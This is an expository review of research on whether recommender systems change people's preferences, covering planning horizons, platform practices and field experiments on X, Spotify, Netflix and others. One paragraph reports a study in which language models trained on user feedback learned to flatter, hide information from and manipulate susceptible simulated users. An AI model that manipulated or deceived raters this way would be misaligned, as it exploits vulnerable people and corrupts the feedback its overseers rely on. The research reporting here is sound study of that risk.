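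The strategy also depends on how people's preferences change. In Dean and Morgenstern's reinforcement model, showing a left-winger a right-wing article moves her left by exactly as much as showing her the opposite left-wing article, because the two minus signs in the update cancel. A click-maximiser would then have no reason to show her right-wing articles. It could polarise her just as much without giving up clicks, as a by-product of showing her what she already likes.

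### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter planning makes recommenders safer. Krueger and colleagues treated short-term planning, or myopia, as a way to hide bad incentives. Others gave examples of systems that plan only one step ahead and influence people, and Minmin Chen reported in a 2019 talk about YouTube that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconciled these views in the 2024 work that introduced the Dynamic Reward MDP. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for it makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The planning horizon affects whether an objective creates this incentive.

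How far ahead a recommender system plans limits which kinds of influence are possible. If changing someone's preferences takes at least 50 recommendations, a system that plans only 10 ahead cannot learn to do so.

The horizon also determines whether influencing the user earns more clicks. In the left-winger example, showing the eight right-wing articles yields 2.3 clicks over 10 recommendations, against 4 without them. The two totals become equal at about 15 recommendations. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases, in which the user has two possible sets of preferences, a particular action permanently switches her from one to the other, and nothing is random. The reward at each step depends on her preferences at that moment, as in click-based systems. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it,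 then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough.

The switch lowers engagement at first, then raises it permanently. The invented user from January values documentaries at 6 and clips at 2. Suppose that after 100 clips she values clips at 7, and that she values them at 4.5 on average along the way. Those 100 clips score 150 points less than documentaries would have. Each later clip scores 1 point more, so another 150 clips make up the loss. The theorem requires only that the new preferences be easier to satisfy, not that they be better or worse for her. It doesn't specify how long "long enough" is, and real preferences can drift back, which would weaken the result.

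The horizon determines whether the system's score includes later drops in engagement caused by its influence on the user, so a short horizon can be more dangerous than a long one. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more clicks now, but the user becomes disillusioned and responds less to everything afterwards. With invented numbers, a trusting user clicks on ordinary news 50% of the time and on clickbait 80% of the time. Once disillusioned, she clicks on news 30% of the time and on clickbait 10%. A myopic system picks clickbait at the first step because 0.8 is more than 0.5, then switches to news, and averages 3.5 clicks over ten steps. A system that shows her only news averages 5. Planning two steps ahead and replanning at each step is enough to make the system choose news throughout.

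A longer horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that the same change could make it worthwhile to foster addiction. The incentive to influence users also needn't rise or fall steadily as the horizon grows. In one of their artificial examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so either shortening or lengthening the horizon could remove the incentive.

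Whether the clickbait system is rewarded for changing the user also depends on the definition. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, which deliberately includes side effects, it has an influence incentive because its best policy changes the user. By Kasirzadeh and Evans' test it doesn't exploit anything, because a myopic system would choose clickbait even if headlines had no effect on trust. The user is disillusioned either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because making a system ignore the future doesn't prevent side effects.

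### What large platforms optimise now

Some parts of today's platforms still optimise for the user's next response. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a multi-armed bandit that picks preview images for videos on a major short-video platform. It tries out the options and increasingly shows the ones that have drawn the best response so far. The platform currently chooses thumbnails for its whole audience, and the developers plan to tailor them to individual viewers. Like the clickbait system, a standard bandit does not account for what a misleading image does to a viewer's trust next week.

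Pinterest has moved towards optimising for retention without using reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, say that reinforcement learning is hard to run in production because it needs huge amounts of interaction data and has to choose among enormous numbers of items. Return visits are also rare, delayed and hard to credit to any one recommendation. So they looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later return. Among people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, about 4% were active at least three days a week for the next two. Saving pins and exploring related pins in depth predicted this change, while skimming many topics predicted a lower chance of it, once they accounted for how much each person had seen.

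They then trained the ranking model to predict such behaviour and added the predictions to its score. On the home feed, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

In one test, Wang and colleagues penalised pins that people open and abandon within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed declining engagement and retention among less active users. The researchers lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, and the trends turned positive.

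Another of Pinterest's rewards comes closer to deliberate influence. It doubles the training weight of pins that a user engaged with and that were unlike any of her established interests, with the stated purpose of helping people build connections to new uses of the site. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%, and time spent rose by 0.15%. The company is rewarding a recommender for leading people beyond their existing interests in order to keep them. But the engineers chose this goal openly, and the system didn't discover it. The test measured clicks and saves, so some users may have found things they would have liked all along.

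Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app has over 400 million daily users, uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains that Kuaishou's OneRec model generates a whole list of videos for a session, whereas older systems score videos one at a time. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised watch time by 0.21% on the main app and 0.71% on a lighter version. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a reward that blends several objectives with one based mainly on how long people play videos. The blended reward did better on interactions such as likes but worse on time spent in the app. For search on Kuaishou, *SaFRO* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day, and tests a new ranking method against reinforcement learning algorithms designed for retention.

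A system described as using reinforcement learning may plan far ahead or only one step ahead. If it is rewarded for playing time, it could get credit for the minutes the user spends on a recommended list, or for everything she watches over the following month. Only the month-long reward gives the system credit for making her easier to please.

None of these results show that a deployed recommender changes preferences as a means to engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that whether real reinforcement learning recommenders discover harmful long-term influence remained an empirical question. Pinterest and Kuaishou report gains in saves, sessions, watch time and return visits, which a system could produce by changing users' tastes or by serving their existing tastes better. Kasirzadeh and Evans' test requires knowing what the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect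 on preferences, a condition that is easy to arrange in a simulation but impossible on a live platform. A company could approximate the test by training two versions, one with credit for later sessions and one without, and surveying both groups of users about what they value.

The same problem arises when companies train language models on people's ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that people rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a good rating by swaying the rater, for instance through flattery or by hiding information. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to identify the susceptible users and manipulate them. This shows learned targeting more directly than the political simulation, because the models weren't limited to choosing among three news sources, but the users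 were simulated here too.

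## What experiments on people have found

The simulated users in the previous section changed because researchers wrote rules that made them change. To learn whether recommendations also change real people, an experimenter can randomly assign people to two groups and show each group different recommendations. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the recommendations caused the difference.

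"Preference" here means how much a person values each item at a given moment, and no experiment measures that directly. Experimenters record related things, such as the stars someone gives a programme, the price she offers for a song, the podcasts she plays, the accounts she follows or her answers to a political survey. Any of these can change while her preferences stay the same.

### Ratings and prices

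Some recommenders show a forecast next to each item, such as how many stars the user will probably give it. After watching a film, the user rates it, and engineers treat that rating as the correct answer when they check and retrain the model. This works only if the forecast doesn't affect the rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review experiments, many of them their own, in which the forecast does affect it.

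*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. In experiments of this kind, researchers either make up a forecast of the participant's rating or take one from a real recommender and move it up or down. Participants' ratings move in the same direction. On a scale of one to five stars, raising the forecast by one star raises the average rating by about 0.35 stars, and the effect grows in proportion to the change in the forecast. Adomavicius and colleagues report the effect for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It depends on how reliable people think the system is, so participants aren't just moving towards any number they see.

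Suppose a viewer would rate a programme 3 if the forecast were also 3, but the system wrongly shows her a 4, and she gives it about 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 stars instead of a full star, and the inflated rating goes into its training data. If the system forecasts 3.35 for a very similar programme, she rates that one 3.12, and the next one 3.04. The mistake fades in this example because each forecast moves her rating only about a third of the way from 3 to the forecast. A runaway loop like the one Kalimeris and colleagues modelled would require her underlying taste to move as well. Most of the experiments measured only immediate effects, so they don't show whether it does. Adomavicius and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts even a day.

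They use "preference pollution" to mean an effect on stated preferences. A viewer who can't decide between 3 and 4 stars might choose the one closer to the forecast, which changes her answer but not her enjoyment. Or she might enjoy the programme more because she expected to. Indecision alone doesn't explain the results very well, since the effect also appears when people rate a joke or programme they have just finished, and they should be fairly sure what they thought of it.

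Recommendations also affect how much people will pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments in which participants named their own price for digital songs, between 0 and 99 cents. The researchers showed random ratings in one experiment and altered versions of a real system's predicted ratings in another. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price, and the ratings still influenced them. Adomavicius and colleagues estimate that participants would pay almost 20% more per extra star. The Carlson School of Management's page on Shawn Curley, one of the researchers, gives 10–15%.

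People have a reason to be careful when they spend their own money, so these results are less likely to come from careless answers. But people might pay more for a song without liking it more, because someone who trusts the system could reasonably take a high forecast as a sign that the song will grow on her.

The team tried seven ways of displaying the forecast, and none eliminated the effect, although graphical displays weakened it when people answered in stars. Average ratings from other users had about the same influence as personal forecasts, and showing both together had no more influence than showing one. But a list of recommended items with no ratings attached produced no discernible bias. Social media feeds and short-video apps generally don't show a predicted score, so we can infer little about them from the 0.35-star effect.

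### What people listen to

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied what people played in a trial of 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries over two weeks in April and May 2019. None had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify, and all were due to see a shelf of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network picked the ten using their music history and demographic information. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

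The comparison is between personalised and popular recommendations, so it can't show what either group would have done without a shelf. Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9% and the number of people who streamed at least one podcast by 36.3%. Together, these figures imply that the average listener in the personalised group streamed about 5% less than the average listener in the other group, so the whole increase in streams came from more people trying podcasts.

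Holtz and colleagues measured the range of each person's listening with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Entropy here measures how evenly a person's streams are spread across thirteen podcast categories. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0. An even split between two categories scores 0.69, and an even split among four scores 1.39. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group.

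This figure is flawed because personalisation drew in people who would not otherwise have listened at all, and they streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each on average. Someone who plays a single podcast with a single category label scores 0, so adding many such people lowers the average even if nobody's listening has narrowed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either kind of recommendation. Entropy in this group fell by about 11.3%, so the newcomers don't explain the narrowing. However, podcast makers choose their own category labels, and some choose several. If the neural network favoured podcasts with fewer labels, entropy would fall even if people's listening was just as varied.

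Listeners also became less like one another, by about 6% on the team's measure. Dean and Morgenstern's model of personalised feeds predicts this pattern, with each user moving towards a few nearby items. But the trial doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed. A system that correctly guesses that someone likes true crime will also narrow her listening, because she no longer has to look through other categories to find it.

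To look for changes in users' preferences, Holtz and colleagues examined streams from parts of the app that the experiment left alone, such as search and the user's own library. In the personalised group, these streams rose by 10.5% and their entropy fell by 3.3%. The team take this as a sign that personalised recommendations may be able to affect preferences. A more ordinary explanation is that users were returning to podcasts they had found on the shelf. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so they had to reach later episodes another way.

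The team followed both groups until mid-July. The differences between them shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some vanished. In the reinforcement model, a changed taste persists after a break, so this result counts against lasting reinforcement, at least from such limited exposure. Two weeks of a shelf that disappears after one play is very little compared with years of a personalised feed, and Holtz and colleagues say that longer exposure may have different effects. They also note that the number of podcasts on the home screen varied considerably in the following months, which makes the later comparisons harder to interpret.

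Earlier field experiments had produced conflicting results on whether personalisation narrows what each person consumes. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which it narrowed consumption, including in sections of a website that were not personalised, and another in which each person's range stayed the same or widened slightly. The algorithms, settings and measures of variety all differed, so the Spotify result may not hold elsewhere.

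### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X that measured political opinions. In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The Following feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The For You feed showed posts from those accounts and others, ranked by an algorithm.

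The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey in July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 people completed both surveys. The researchers ran the experiment without X's cooperation.

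Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had used the chronological one. The team could therefore test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The rest kept the feed they had.

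The second survey asked people to rank policy issues by priority and give their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. It also measured partisanship and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely participants' answers vary. In the table, a positive number means more engagement, more conservative answers or a larger share of conservative accounts. For partisanship and affective polarisation, only the size of the number matters.

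| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
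| Conservative share of accounts followed | 0.17 | 0.01 |

If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the last column would show roughly the same numbers as the middle one with the signs reversed. The combined index of attitudes would be about −0.12. The estimate is 0.02, and its reported P value implies a 95% range of about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal is well outside that range, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the missing effect. The switch-off sample was about three times larger than the switch-on sample.

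An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small for any one person. If answers follow a bell curve, it moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on thought the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. In the same two groups, 40.9% and 33.4% respectively had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

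The team paid a few hundred participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. The liberal share differed less, at 33.0% and 32.0%. News organisations wrote 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed, while political activists wrote 27.3%, compared with 21.5%. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

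The accounts that people followed changed too, according to data from the 2,387 participants who agreed to share their usernames. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The increase came mainly from follows of conservative activists, and the experiment had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. The new follows also changed what these people would see if they returned to the chronological feed, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%.

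Following an account is a lasting choice, which makes it better evidence of preference than a single click. But a user may have agreed with these activists all along and only just discovered them. Experiments on Netflix, on MovieLens and with a sleep reminder are more helpful with this problem.

The results support part of the path Kasirzadeh and Evans described, in which recommendations change opinions and opinions change later clicks. Changing the recommendations on X changed users' opinions. Engagement also rose, but the experiment can't show whether people used X more because their opinions had changed or because the algorithm picked more entertaining posts. It also doesn't show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in order to change anyone.

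Another part of the results fits less well with Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, which assumed that partisans who see the other side's articles move further towards their own side. Conservative material made up 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats in the X experiment saw in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed, but their views barely moved in either direction. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and 9.3% is still little exposure to the other side, so this is weak evidence against the assumption.

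People who quit or ignored their instructions could have distorted the results. About a fifth of participants left before the second survey, and those who had to change feeds left slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). To see how much this could matter, Gauthier and colleagues removed the most extreme answers from the group that had lost fewer people, first at one end of the scale and then at the other. They concluded that dropouts did not explain the results. Most participants (85%) said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The team could check this directly for those with the browser extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so not following instructions would normally make the effects look smaller.

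The attitude results come from a survey people took while still using their assigned feeds. Someone who has spent the week reading posts about immigration may rank it higher that day without caring more about it in general. This concern is strongest for policy priorities and weaker for the accounts people followed, which the team collected from X itself. The results are also specific to one platform in the summer of 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. X has since changed its feed.

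### Why switching off can miss an earlier effect

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm had found no political effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). The samples included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

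Guess and colleagues found that users on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not detectably change. According to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments with Meta also found no change in attitudes when users saw fewer reshared posts or less content from people who shared their politics.

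It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm had no effect on political attitudes. But these users had already spent years with it, and the experiment tested only what happened when it stopped. Write A(past, present) for the average attitude of people who used one feed in the past and use another now. The two halves of the X experiment measured different things:

switch-on effect = A(chronological, algorithmic) − A(chronological, chronological)

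switch-off effect = A(algorithmic, chronological) − A(algorithmic, algorithmic)

Suppose people start at 0, and a few weeks of the algorithm lead them to follow accounts that move them to 0.12. Suppose also that they keep following those accounts whichever feed they use. Then A(chronological, chronological) is 0 and the other three averages are all 0.12. The switch-on effect is 0.12 and the switch-off effect is 0, although the algorithm has moved everyone who ever used it. If the algorithm's influence instead faded as soon as people left it, A(algorithmic, chronological) would be 0 and the switch-off effect would be −0.12. A switch-off test can therefore find zero either because the algorithm never did anything or because its effect doesn't wear off during the test.

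Gauthier and colleagues favour the second reading, because people who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before. They add that leaving a platform altogether has sometimes had political effects in experiments. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, people who deactivated their accounts reported fewer net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivating an account removes the posts from followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so it can undo effects that persist when only the feed changes. But it also removes friends' posts, adverts and the time spent scrolling, so it is not a clean test of the explanation.

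This reading of the X results has two problems. The lasting effect would be A(algorithmic, chronological) − A(chronological, chronological), but those groups weren't randomly assigned, because participants had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Users of the chronological feed were on average slightly older and more educated, and they used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that people who make the effort to choose a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey didn't capture, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts.

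The other problem is that many people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one had presumably used the algorithmic feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and it was the default. If their first exposure had a full and permanent effect, seven more weeks should not have changed them much. Perhaps that exposure was brief, or the algorithm had changed under X's new owner. Both explanations are compatible with lasting effects. But the effects of the earlier exposure may instead have faded.

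Researchers can test directly whether an algorithm's effects last by switching it on for some people, switching it off again, and surveying everyone several months later. Holtz and colleagues did something close to this on Spotify and found that the effects faded. The X experiment had no follow-up of this kind, so its evidence for persistence comes from the accounts people follow and from the group that switched the algorithm off. The effects may really last longer on X, because a followed account keeps delivering posts until the user unfollows it, whereas listening to a podcast usually takes a new decision each time.

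A better experiment would assign people at random to one of two feeds on the day they join a platform, before they have followed anyone. A year later, the experimenters could move half of each group to the other feed. Comparing the four groups would separate the algorithm's initial effects from its continuing ones, and no one would have chosen their earlier feed. Outside researchers would struggle to run this trial because they would have to find people before they sign up, but a platform could do it easily.

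### Changing what the algorithm shows

Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, including topics, tone, sources and the time people spend. Other experimenters have kept a recommender running and changed a specific feature of its output.

In four experiments published in 2025, with nearly 9,000 participants, Naijia Liu and colleagues used a website they had built to look like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They made the recommendations politically balanced or slanted, to imitate the filter bubbles that YouTube's critics describe. The slant had limited effects on people's policy attitudes, even though it was heavy-handed.

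This is good evidence that a few slanted recommendations don't quickly radicalise the average viewer. It can't rule out a slow effect, because the exposure was short. The study also gave people no way to follow new accounts that would keep supplying posts for weeks, which seemed to matter on X. Gauthier and colleagues cite other studies of YouTube and of Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, but those studies mostly concern what the systems show people, not whether it changes them.

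Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, also in 2025, found a clearer effect on X with a narrower change. Their browser extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down in users' algorithmic feeds. The trial lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The difference was about two points on a scale of 0 to 100.

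Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect on affective polarisation from either switch. They suggest that feelings about the parties are hard to move over a short period, but Piccardi's team moved them in ten days. The two experiments also changed different things. Piccardi's team targeted the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party. Switching on X's algorithm brought in more posts from activists, but also more entertainment, whose share of posts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. This mixture could easily leave average feelings about the parties unchanged while still shifting opinions about Ukraine, on which the posts may have leaned mostly one way.

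The studies also measured different outcomes, which matters when comparing the null results with the others. Guess et al. and Liu et al. measured political attitudes, but a recommender could change someone's taste in videos considerably without affecting her views on any policy. Their findings are therefore weak evidence about whether months of short clips would make her value documentaries less. The Spotify trial is closer to that question, but it measured what people played without asking what they would have liked to play.

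## Telling a changed preference from a newly discovered one

The invented user whose feed filled with clips mostly opened documentaries in January and clips in June. She switched because how much she valued each had changed, but her platform has only the record of what she opened, and at least six explanations fit that record.

| Explanation | What differs between January and June | Does a fixed objective still exist? |
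|---|---|---|
| Changed taste | How much she enjoys clips and documentaries | No, because the values themselves have moved |
| Discovered taste | Her own estimate of how much she enjoys clips | Yes, she enjoyed them all along without knowing it |
| New facts | What she knows about particular items | Yes, she wants the same qualities and knows better which items have them |
| System learning | What the system knows about her, and so what it shows her | Yes, nothing about her has changed |
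| Strategy | How she uses clicks to steer her feed | Yes, but her clicks also depend on how she thinks the algorithm works |
| Impulse | How often the feed tempts her into something she regrets | Only if someone decides that her considered view counts and her impulses don't |

Several of these can be true at once, but only a changed taste removes the single reward function that the gap formula requires. If she discovered a taste she already had, a designer could in principle score both feeds by that taste. Her survey answer in January would then have been honest but mistaken, whereas if her taste changed, both of her answers were right.

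### The sleep-reminder experiment

The most detailed field evidence for system learning comes from a campaign that backfired. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record videos of less than thirty seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until a reminder had appeared in that user's feed. The campaign lasted about a week, and Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from each group for eight more weeks.

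During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks, then the difference became too small to detect.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign showed the system a demand it had been failing to meet. Their model gives the user a fixed taste θ (theta) for celebrity content, between 0 and 1, while the platform has only an estimate of θ and sets the share of celebrity content, λ (lambda), equal to that estimate. The amount she watches increases with

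1 − (θ − λ)²

which is largest when the share matches her taste. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the platform's estimate is 0.5, so the match is 0.84. Since the platform shows her too little celebrity content, it learns little about how much she likes it. It also leaves the feed alone when its estimate moves only slightly, because updating is costly. Luo and colleagues call this range the inaction zone. If ordinary clicks would move the estimate to 0.54 and the platform ignores changes smaller than 0.2, nothing happens. If the responses to the campaign move it to 0.74, the platform updates the feed and the match rises to about 0.97. She then watches more, although her taste never changed.

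The model assumes that θ is constant, so evidence against a change in taste has to come from the data. The effect lasted for weeks and the mix of videos in the feed changed too, whereas Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion or novelty would have produced a brief effect limited to the reminder videos. Categories that celebrity fans also tended to watch gained the most, as one would expect if the system had updated its estimate of these users' tastes. However, a recommender responds to its users' behaviour, so the feed would also have changed if the campaign had given people a small new taste or a habit of staying up late.

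Some of the results don't fit well with the discovery of an unmet demand. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share of games rose by 3.9% in both periods. The average user was already getting about eight celebrity entertainment videos a day, and even the fifth of users with the lowest share were getting roughly three, so it's unclear why one more would teach the system so much. Luo and colleagues argue against advertising effects on the grounds that the intervention was only one video out of 400 a day, but such a small intervention also gives the system little information.

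Luo and colleagues also tested whether users had changed by measuring the share of recommended videos that people watched. It rose in almost every category. A rise concentrated in celebrity-related categories would have suggested that the reminders worked as adverts for celebrity content. The researchers found no significant relationship between the rise and how closely a category was related to celebrities (P = 0.23), but this result is compatible with a relationship about half as steep as the one they found for recommendations. They explain the general rise by better matching within categories. A greater appetite for short videos would also explain it, and they accept that they can't fully exclude a stronger connection to the platform. Time spent on live streams didn't change, which makes a general attachment to the app less likely but doesn't rule out a stronger taste for short videos.

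Their model also predicts that the system should learn most about users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, with increases in celebrity recommendations of 1.1% and 1.7% for the two middle groups, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. The data show that the campaign changed both the feed and how people used the app, but they don't rule out a change in people's tastes. To find out, the platform could have given both groups the same feed after the campaign. If the treated users still stayed up later, the difference would have come from them rather than from the feed.

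### How much viewing comes from recommendations

Another approach is to estimate how much people would have watched without a recommendation. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Netflix, fitted a model of daily viewing choices to data from two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. In the model, a title's appeal depends on what the user has watched before, and recommending the title adds to that appeal. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular ones and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used a decade ago. The team checked the model against a randomised experiment that changed how often different categories appeared. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation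 of 0.86 with the experimental results.

Zielnicki and colleagues then compared the chance that a user watches a title the system has picked for her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They split the difference into three parts:

- Selection accounts for 51.3%. The system picks people who were already more likely to watch the title.
- Exposure accounts for 6.8%. A recommendation makes any user more likely to watch it.
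- Targeting accounts for 41.9%. The people the system picks respond to a recommendation more strongly than average.

They also report that exposure triples the average user's chance of watching. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 with one. The increase of 2 is 6.8% of the total difference, so the total is about 29. A targeted user's chance is then about 30 in 1,000 with the recommendation, and would have been about 16 without it. These numbers are rough, because the published figures are averages across titles. An analyst who credited the recommendation with the whole difference would count 29 extra viewers per 1,000, when about 15 of them would have watched anyway.

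We can't treat the selection share as the user's original taste, though, because it depends on her viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to create. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for crime dramas, the model would count that taste under selection. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the effects of past choices from stable tastes.

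### Exposure and information

A recommendation makes people aware of an item and also tells them something about it. The MovieLens experiment separated these effects. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) set out the plan in *The Value of Recommender Systems* before they had results. For each user, they sorted the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings into groups of three with similar predictions, then randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure set and one to a recommendation set. They never recommended the control films or asked about them. For films in the exposure set, they showed the user the poster and asked what rating she would expect to give the film and how sure she was. They did the same for the recommendation set, but those films could also appear among the eight "top picks" on her home page, where she could see the site's predicted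 rating. The team repeated the questions when users logged in, at most once a day, to compare a user's expectations before and after a recommendation.

The difference between the control and exposure sets measures the effect of knowing that a film exists, and the difference between the exposure and recommendation sets measures what a recommendation adds. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports that recommendations increased viewing beyond the effect of exposure. They changed users' beliefs about the films, and those beliefs helped explain what users watched. Recommendations also reduced uncertainty about the films users were most unsure about and led users to look for more information.

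This supports the new-facts explanation. A user who expects to rate a film 3, learns more about it and then expects to rate it 4 hasn't changed what she likes in films. Her expectation is an estimate of the objective, which is how much she enjoys the film when she sees it. But she may not have learned anything, because the experiments on ratings and prices showed that people move their own ratings towards a forecast, even for programmes they have just watched. Aridor and colleagues knew of an older finding of this kind, and planned to use the fall in uncertainty as evidence that users were learning. But seeing a number on the screen could also make people feel surer of an answer without making it more accurate. Comparing expectations with ratings given after viewing would help, since real information should bring the two closer together.

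### Discovering a taste

People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who places a fixed value on each kind of item but has to learn those values from experience. After every session, she knows roughly how much she enjoyed the whole session, but not how much each item contributed. She then uses least squares to find the values that best fit all her past sessions. The theory is about when her estimates reach the true values.

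Whether a user discovers her errors depends less on how much she watches than on how the mix varies. Suppose documentaries are really worth 6 to her and clips 2, but she believes they are worth 5 and 3. If every session contains one of each, she expects 8 and gets 8 on average, so she has no reason to correct either estimate. A session with only a clip would give her 2 when she expected 3, and she would start to learn. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who knows a consumer's errors could design bundles that keep her mistaken while she continues to buy.

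The estimates can also move in ways that look like changes in taste. In one example, a consumer has tried four goods, A, B, C and D, once each on their own. She has also had A with B, B with C, and C with D. Now she tries A again and enjoys it 1 more than she expected. Her estimate for A rises by 0.38. Her estimate for B falls by 0.15, because she now attributes more of her enjoyment of A and B together to A, and less to B. Her estimate for C rises by 0.06 and her estimate for D falls by 0.03. Surveys taken before and after would suggest that she had come to like B less, although she hadn't tried B in between and her taste for it hadn't changed.

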